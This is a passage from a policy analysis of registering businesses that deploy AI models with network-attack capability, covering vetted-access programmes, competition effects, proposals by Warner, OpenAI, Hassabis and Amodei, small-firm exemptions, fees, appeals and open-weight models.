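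How operators gain access also affects who benefits. A freelance tester can pass an identity check as easily as a bank employee, so that level of OpenAI's programme imposes almost no fixed cost on applicants. An invitation depends on reputation, which newcomers lack. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) names 17 participating companies. Eight are banks or asset managers, and most of the others sell security or networking products, among them Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. OpenAI chose which participants to advertise, so the full list may look different. The company also committed $10 million in credits to smaller defenders, with early grants to firms such as Semgrep and Trail of Bits, but it looks for teams with a proven track record.

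Both AI companies sell tools that find flaws in software, so some of the firms they vet are also competitors. Bell was in the same position when outside equipment needed its connecting unit. A security company that gets a strong model two months early can find flaws that its rivals miss and win their clients.

There is no direct evidence that OpenAI or Anthropic has used vetting to hold back competitors. A supplier earns money from each customer it admits, and the two companies compete for security firms, which limits how far either can impose harsh terms on them. The incentive to refuse applicants grows if only one supplier offers the capability, as Anthropic did for a while in the spring, or if the supplier could sell directly to the applicant's clients. A supplier could also refuse applicants out of caution alone, because it takes the blame when an unknown customer misuses its model. OpenAI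 did not disclose in either of its announcements how many applicants it refused or why, which a competition authority would need to know first.

Competitors can also affect the supplier. Amazon, whose report led to the export controls, is a Glasswing partner that sells Anthropic's models through its cloud service and develops its own models. Finding weaknesses is useful, and the report is not evidence of bad faith. But the government acted on information from a company with commercial interests as both Anthropic's partner and its competitor, before government scientists had published any view. Judging by Callander and Li's model, the remedy here is to pay for independent tests, as it is for a register.

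Anthropic's choice of customers then influenced the government's. When Commerce partly restored access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, it listed more than 100 American institutions that could use the model without a licence, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Many of them were already Glasswing members, according to a source quoted in Hiru News' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to trusted US organizations*. Organisations that Anthropic had picked in the spring were therefore more likely to be on the list and regain access first. John Coleman of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free speech group, complained that "no one knows how these companies are picked". Foreign governments and companies, including some in allied countries, were left out.

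## Applying the evidence to a register of AI deployers

The best-known plans for registering or testing AI impose duties on developers, so anyone who wants a register of deployers has to adapt them. The plans differ most in what officials could refuse to allow.

### Five proposals

McKernon and colleagues propose that developers register a frontier model before its public release and confirm the entry twice a year. Each entry would list the model's size, the computing power used to develop it, its security standards and its test results. Developers could group related models into a family to save work. Governments would run the register with little outsourcing.

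Senator Mark Warner proposed the Secure AI Act in July 2026. The bill would require a provider to enter a frontier model in a public registry before putting it on the market, and to give the National Security Agency access to it at least 21 days beforehand, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026). The fine of at least $100,000 a day is for denying that access, not for failing to register, and the provider would first get seven days to comply. Officials could not block a release. The law firm doubted that Congress would pass the bill in its current form this session.

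Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wants an AI watchdog like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry-funded body that polices brokerage firms under the Securities and Exchange Commission. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), developers would at first submit models for testing voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. Fortune (2026) reports that the leading developers would pay for the body and that its board would include independent experts and people from the open-source community.

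The Trump administration considered a similar watchdog (Claims Journal, *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*, 2026), and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent discussed the idea with the industry. By September, Bessent was telling AI companies that the government would not absolve them of responsibility, according to Pringle's *If AI is going to destroy humanity, Scott Bessent says hyperscalers* (2026).

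OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint published in June, would require developers of the most capable models to submit them to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body, for testing before release. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a model. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

In November, Anthropic's chief executive proposed a stricter plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). It includes mandatory risk assessments, outside tests, evaluators inside the companies, and a waiting period before a much stronger model may help build the next one. It would also let the government block a model's training, internal use or release.

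| Proposal | Who must act | What officials could refuse |
|---|---|---|
| McKernon and colleagues | Developers. Users must check the register | An incomplete filing |
| Warner's bill | Providers of frontier models | Nothing |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Developers of the most capable models | Nothing |
| Hassabis's body | Developers of frontier models | Nothing at first. Later, the release of a model that fails |
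| Amodei's plan | Frontier developers | Release, training and internal use |

None of these proposals would clearly list a small security firm that runs a downloaded model, though some come close. McKernon and colleagues would require users to check that a model is on the register, and OpenAI would bar federal agencies from using unevaluated frontier systems. Warner's definition of a frontier model includes a system that combines several models, so a deployer who assembles one might count as a provider.

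### The capture dispute

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". He argues that its costs are fixed, so a big company with one family of models can absorb them, but they are too high for the many small custom models that businesses use (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). Many of these belong to deployers who have adapted someone else's model. Sacks's objection therefore applies more directly to a register of deployers than to Amodei's plan, which targets frontier developers.

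A frontier rule exempts small firms only if its threshold stays above their models. In October Sacks criticised a draft bill, which he said Anthropic had written, for treating every model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations as frontier. *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) reports that he expected the threshold to eventually cover start-ups.

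Rough arithmetic supports him. An H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Assuming it achieves 40 per cent of that in practice and rents for $2 an hour, the threshold corresponds to about 7 million chip-hours, or $14 million. A well-funded start-up can already pay that, and newer chips keep lowering the price.

Other critics care more about who writes the rules. Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, argues that the big companies do not need to capture regulations they originated. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, favours regulation but would not let Anthropic and OpenAI design it. Having a public agency write the rules after open consultation would address much of this criticism.

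Amodei's motives are hard to infer from the plan. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic already hosts outside evaluators, has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, and will try a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones. A law requiring such steps would therefore cost Anthropic less than it would cost a competitor starting from nothing. The theory of raising rivals' costs predicts that a company in this position would support such a law, but a company that sincerely feared the risks would support it too. The plan's effects on entry matter more than its supporters' motives.

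Sacks prefers product liability as an alternative, which lets injured people sue. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks told the companies to slow down if they wished, but to stop asking for an approval process that overrides liability. Amodei replies that companies need both, and that obeying a safety law should not protect them from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes this reply and agrees with it in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

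The medical device evidence favours the combination, because liability seems to have improved safety more at large firms than at small ones, which have less to lose. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, adds that courts would struggle to tell a fault in the model from a mistake by the deployer, and that insurers have little history to use in pricing the risk. A register would at least help victims find out whom to sue.

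Safety advocates also reply to Sacks, according to VandeHei and Allen, that small models can be dangerous too, especially if anyone can download and alter them. This is a good argument against exempting small models, but it doesn't show that a register would reach the people who misuse them.

Neel Guha, Christie Lawrence and colleagues doubt that such rules are feasible. Their paper, *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, assesses disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing, and warns that a rule often does not fit the harm that prompted it, that its goals can conflict, and that the government may lack the technical capacity to apply it. Khan (2026) finds several such problems in OpenAI's blueprint, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, in a commentary with the same title. The blueprint never defines "severe risk", on which its main duties depend. In 2022, Congress ordered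 companies to report serious cyber incidents, and four years later officials still had no settled definition of one.

Hacking is a partial exception, because AISI can already measure how well models hack on a simulated network, though governments have not agreed on a common test. A register could therefore begin with hacking and add other capabilities once somebody can measure them.

### The argument that registration entrenches incumbents

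Spelled out, the critics' case has four premises:

1. Registering costs a firm about the same whatever its sales.
2. The cost drives out some small deployers or stops them from starting.
3. Established firms escape the cost, or gain more from weaker competition than they pay.
4. Nothing soon reverses their gain.

If all four hold, the register entrenches incumbents.

The cost in premise 1 is only partly fixed, and the fixed share depends on what the authority requires. A form or a security officer costs a small firm as much as a large one, but the cost of identity checks and stored logs grows with the number of customers.

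Premise 2 has strong support where firms had to gather expensive evidence. Fewer firms introduced new drugs after the 1962 amendments, and more firms entered when the FDA stopped requiring full approval for some devices. There is much less evidence on light duties, because nobody in these fields isolated the effect of a filing requirement alone on entry.

Special terms for existing firms, such as the EU's transitional period for crypto firms and the American list of approved chip buyers in the Emirates, make premise 3 true almost automatically. The premise can also hold when rules treat all firms equally, because they can still raise rivals' costs, though this effect is weaker where customers can run an open-weight model themselves.

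The evidence on premise 4 is mixed. Most of the increase in concentration that followed the EU's data protection law faded within a year, but the four largest drug firms still had double their earlier share of new-drug sales several years after the 1962 amendments. Even a short-lived increase could be serious in AI, because a delay of a few months can cover the whole period in which a new capability is scarce.

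The argument therefore works well against a slow, discretionary licence that favours existing firms, but premises 2 and 3 are weak when applied to a cheap filing required of everyone.

### The argument for exempting small firms

The usual remedy rests on premises of its own:

1. The same duty takes a larger share of a small firm's income.
2. New competitors usually start small.
3. Small deployers can do little harm.
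4. Firms will not shrink or split up in order to qualify.
5. Nothing short of an exemption would relieve them.

Premise 1 is correct for any fixed cost. Small American firms spend a low share of wages on regulation mostly because of existing exemptions. Premise 2 is usually right, although some newcomers to the British crypto register were very large firms such as BlackRock.

Premise 3 fails for hacking, because a two-person firm can afford the computing used to compromise AISI's test network. Some of GAO's fictitious companies also obtained licences for radioactive material without having any sales.

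Premise 4 is unreliable, as the bunching of banks and listed companies showed.

Premise 5 is incomplete because there are cheaper ways to comply, such as lower fees, outside experts and the reuse of evidence, which lets generic drug makers compete. There is still a case for an exemption where smaller firms cause less harm, as with the audit of client money at British payment firms, and where the deployer's system cannot do anything dangerous.

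### Three deployers with one capability

An example with invented figures illustrates the difference. Three security companies use the same network-attack capability to test their clients' defences.

| Yearly cost as a share of revenue | $2 million firm | $50 million firm | $50 billion firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat duty costing $200,000 | 10% | 0.4% | 0.0004% |
| The same duty, only above $500 million in revenue | Nothing | Nothing | 0.0004% |
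| Duty triggered by the capability, costing $5,000 | 0.25% | 0.01% | 0.00001% |

If the smallest firm has a profit margin of 10 per cent, the flat duty takes its entire profit. The revenue threshold removes that problem but exempts two of the three firms from any control. A criminal whom the largest firm turns away could take the same request to either of the others.

The duty costs each deployer only $5,000 because the provider has already tested the model. The deployer only has to document what it controls, such as who its clients are, whether they own the networks it attacks, and how it keeps its logs. If a hundred deployers each had to get a separate $200,000 assessment, the total would be $20 million, while one shared assessment and a hundred $5,000 filings would cost $700,000.

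The assumption that the test can be reused is weak. If the smallest firm has retrained the model, or downloaded one and changed its safeguards, the provider's results no longer apply to its system. A new $60,000 assessment would cost the firm 3 per cent of its revenue, far less than 10 per cent but possibly still enough to discourage a founder.

### What triggers the duty

A capability trigger fits the register's purpose better than one based on revenue or training compute. The main way to avoid a duty triggered by capability is to give up the risky capability. OpenAI also called for capability-based national rules in a policy statement, and Warner's bill defines a frontier model by what it can do.

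However, a deployer cannot easily test its own system, and the software around a model can make it much more capable. Warner's phrase "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" would also cover a great many models if officials read it broadly, including ones people use only for translation.

An authority could test the models itself and publish a list of those covered, so that deployers could look up their model instead of paying for an evaluation. The duty to register could apply only to deployers who control the safeguards or have persuaded the provider to relax them, so an office that uses Astra with OpenAI's ordinary safeguards would not have to register. The register would still miss an unlisted model that clever software had made more capable. The authority could narrow this gap by also covering anyone who sells automated attacks on networks as a service.

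### Cutting the cost and keeping the control

Regulators can lower compliance costs for small firms without exempting them from supervision. The EU, for example, lets small device makers use an outside compliance expert. Exemptions are still reasonable for some duties. A firm with five clients may not need a yearly audit if it keeps logs that officials can request.

Reusing a provider's tests would probably save deployers the most money, but it can give the provider power over them. Under a scheme like China's, a provider that also competes with its customers could delay the documents they need to register. To prevent this, the law could require providers to deposit their test results with the authority so that any deployer could cite them.

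Providers would object that competitors were benefiting from their work. The drug law addressed that objection by restoring part of the original maker's patent life, but colchicine's price shows how expensive an overly generous reward can be. Giving model providers a share of the filing fees might be enough. One poor assessment would also affect every deployer that relied on it, so the authority should rerun a sample of the tests.

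Fees can be proportional to revenue without weakening any duty. A charge of 0.01 per cent of revenue would cost the three invented firms $200, $5,000 and $5 million. Entry rose after American generic drug makers got scaled fees, which is encouraging, though the fees were not the only change. A regulator that gets most of its budget from one company may hesitate to punish it. Capping the fee and funding the rest of the budget from taxes would reduce that dependence. Steep fee discounts achieve little if the evidence firms must submit remains expensive.

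### Criteria, deadlines and appeals

Published criteria let a small firm judge its chances before it spends money. Telephone makers in 1975 could read the standard they had to meet, but foreign router makers in 2026 cannot tell how much American production is enough.

Published requirements also help dishonest applicants prepare. To limit this, officials can publish the duties and the pass mark but keep the test questions secret, and they can still visit applicants. They should also avoid prescribing one technical design, since newcomers would then have to copy the incumbents.

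Deadlines matter because a long wait, like the one for the British crypto register, can use up a newcomer's head start. Under OpenAI's blueprint, a developer may go ahead if the agency misses its deadline. Khan objects that this makes the rule weakest when the agency is busiest, and suggests a time-limited extension instead.

This problem would affect a deployer register more than a scheme for a few developers. If officials can examine 1,000 applications a year and 3,000 arrive, automatic acceptance would admit two out of three unexamined, and a criminal could apply when the queue is longest. Automatic refusal would be worse for competition, because it would turn away honest newcomers when the agency lacked the staff to examine their applications.

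As a compromise, the authority could let an applicant start with a few identified clients while officials review its application, and lift the limit if they raise no objection. The funding gains of firms in the British financial sandbox are encouraging but modest evidence for this approach. A limited start could also give an attacker temporary access, so the authority would need to confirm the applicant's identity and the network owner's consent before the first use.

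Refused firms need written reasons and an inexpensive appeal to someone outside the licensing office. An applicant cannot contest an unexplained refusal, which is a weakness of the router rule. Nobody has measured how much appeals help newcomers, and large firms may use them more because they can afford lawyers. Strict time limits and written procedures would keep the cost of appealing down.

Amodei wants a defined process for blocking models that prevents arbitrary, secret judgements. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) supports the power to block but thinks contested judgements are unavoidable given the current science of risk assessment. That is probably true of new frontier models, but most decisions about deployers are simpler because officials can check whether a client exists and whether it consented.

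### Who decides

The gatekeeper should not compete with applicants for customers. Bell had this conflict of interest when it made its competitors rent its connecting unit, and AI companies that vet security firms have a similar one. But an independent agency may know less about the technology and take longer than OpenAI, which admitted thousands of individuals to its vetted access programme within months.

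An industry-funded body would have the expertise, but its board members could choose standards that suited their own products. Hassabis proposes a board with a majority of independent members, and FINRA reserves some board seats for small firms. Small brokers have still declined in number. FINRA's membership fell from about 5,000 firms in 2007 to about 3,300 in 2023, partly because of mergers and a shift of business to other kinds of adviser. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us*, argues from financial history that such bodies are useful only for limited tasks, alongside a public regulator.

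Private assessors are another option. Lorica warns that before the financial crisis, credit rating agencies were paid by the banks whose securities they rated and gave top grades to many bad securities. Lorica prefers the example of Underwriters Laboratories, a product-testing organisation with independent standards. Khan questions whether frontier AI needs private assessors, since the government could examine about five developers itself.

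That reasoning is weaker for deployers, because there could be thousands of them. The authority would probably need outside assessors, but it could assign one to each firm instead of letting the firm choose. It should also have enough assessors ready before the duty begins, to avoid a shortage like the one among Europe's device certifiers.

Whoever writes the test needs similar independence. OpenAI's blueprint would have CAISI develop some of its measurements with the companies it measures. Khan argues that a law that looks neutral would then contain the industry's own standards. Companies have to contribute because they have much of the expertise, but a public body can publish the methods, have outsiders check them and make the final choice.

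### Penalties and withdrawal

A register needs a credible way to remove offenders. Removal can reduce harm for a time, as the methamphetamine closures of 1995 did, but a regulator may hesitate to remove a firm as big as McKesson.

Authorities could avoid that choice by suspending only the risky capability. A large deployer would lose its network-attack service but keep its accounting software, which makes the threat of suspension more believable. A suspension should take effect immediately if an attack is under way. Otherwise it should take effect only after notice, because competitors can report one another, as Amazon did with Anthropic.

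Fines raise the same question of scale as fees. A minimum of $100,000 a day, as in Warner's bill, would over 20 days take all of the smallest invented firm's annual revenue and 0.004 per cent of the largest firm's. A percentage of turnover, which McKernon and colleagues prefer, would treat firms more evenly. It would do little to a criminal with no turnover, so the authority still needs the power to exclude.

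### Measuring the effect on entry

A register that covers every deployer at once would leave researchers no unregistered firms for comparison. The authority could first cover one capability, such as hacking, and compare the registered services with AI services without that capability. The comparison would be imperfect because the markets differ, but better than any available for routers or American satellites.

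Before the register opens, officials should record how many deployers offer the capability, along with their sales, prices and age. Once it opens, they need to publish the number of applications, withdrawals and refusals, as well as waiting times, by size of firm. Publishing only refusals would be misleading, as the British crypto register showed.

These figures leave out founders who never applied, so the review would also need to survey investors and would-be applicants. Collecting the data also burdens the firms the review is meant to protect, though most of it could come from their filings. Setting the rule to expire unless legislators renew it would force them to read the results, but it would also leave investors less certain about the rules.

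### Open-weight models

Anyone can run a downloaded model without telling the authority, and criminals have good reason to do so. A register can list the businesses that offer such models, let customers check them, and make unregistered commercial operation an offence, but it cannot screen people who run a model in private. Khan sees the same gap in OpenAI's blueprint, because developers cannot report incidents they cannot observe.

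A duty on hosts that rent out computing power, based on the amount they rent out, would catch the training of large models and some bulk services, but hardly any attacks. If the full $168 cost of Astra's median test run were spent on H100 chips at the assumed $2 an hour, it would buy 84 chip-hours. A data centre with 760 H100s, roughly the level at which the November chip rule requires a licence, supplies that in less than seven minutes. An open model may need more attempts, but the volume would still not look unusual to a host.

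Hosts could refuse deployers that the authority has removed, keep records of who rented which machines, and act quickly on reports of attacks. Providers could require resellers to show a registration number, which would hinder the illegal resellers that Britain's cyber agency has seen. Giving hosts the harder task of judging whether each customer is dangerous would probably work badly, because banks and company-formation firms have barely distinguished risky customers from safe ones.

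Heavy liability for hosts would also harm competition. Hosts afraid of penalties might refuse small or foreign deployers, much as American exporters dropped Chinese customers that were not on any restricted list. The checks would be a heavier expense for a small cloud company than for Amazon. Even perfect host checks would miss deployers who own their hardware.

Governments could go further and restrict the publication or use of capable open-weight models, but this would weaken a source of competition that a register is supposed to preserve. If a business can run a downloaded model for $30 per user each month, a provider can't charge much more than that for a similar service. A filing requirement that adds $2 to the business's cost would raise this price limit to $32. A ban would remove the limit, and the firms that train closed models would gain most.

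The safety gain from a national ban would be uncertain, because copies already abroad would remain available and criminals could ignore it. A ban might still be worth the loss of competition if the capability could kill many people and officials acted before anyone released a model that had it. For hacking, lighter duties seem more sensible. A business that uses an open model only on its own systems could follow published rules without applying, much as under the NRC's proposed general licences, while one that offers attacks to clients would register.

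Open models have trailed closed ones by only a few months on AISI's cyber tests, so a register that starts when a closed model first gains a hacking ability might restrict access to that ability for only about half a year. That may still give defenders useful time to repair their systems. Once an open model has the same ability, screening honest deployers protects the public much less, although their records can still help investigators. The stricter duties for that ability should then end unless officials can show that they still prevent harm.
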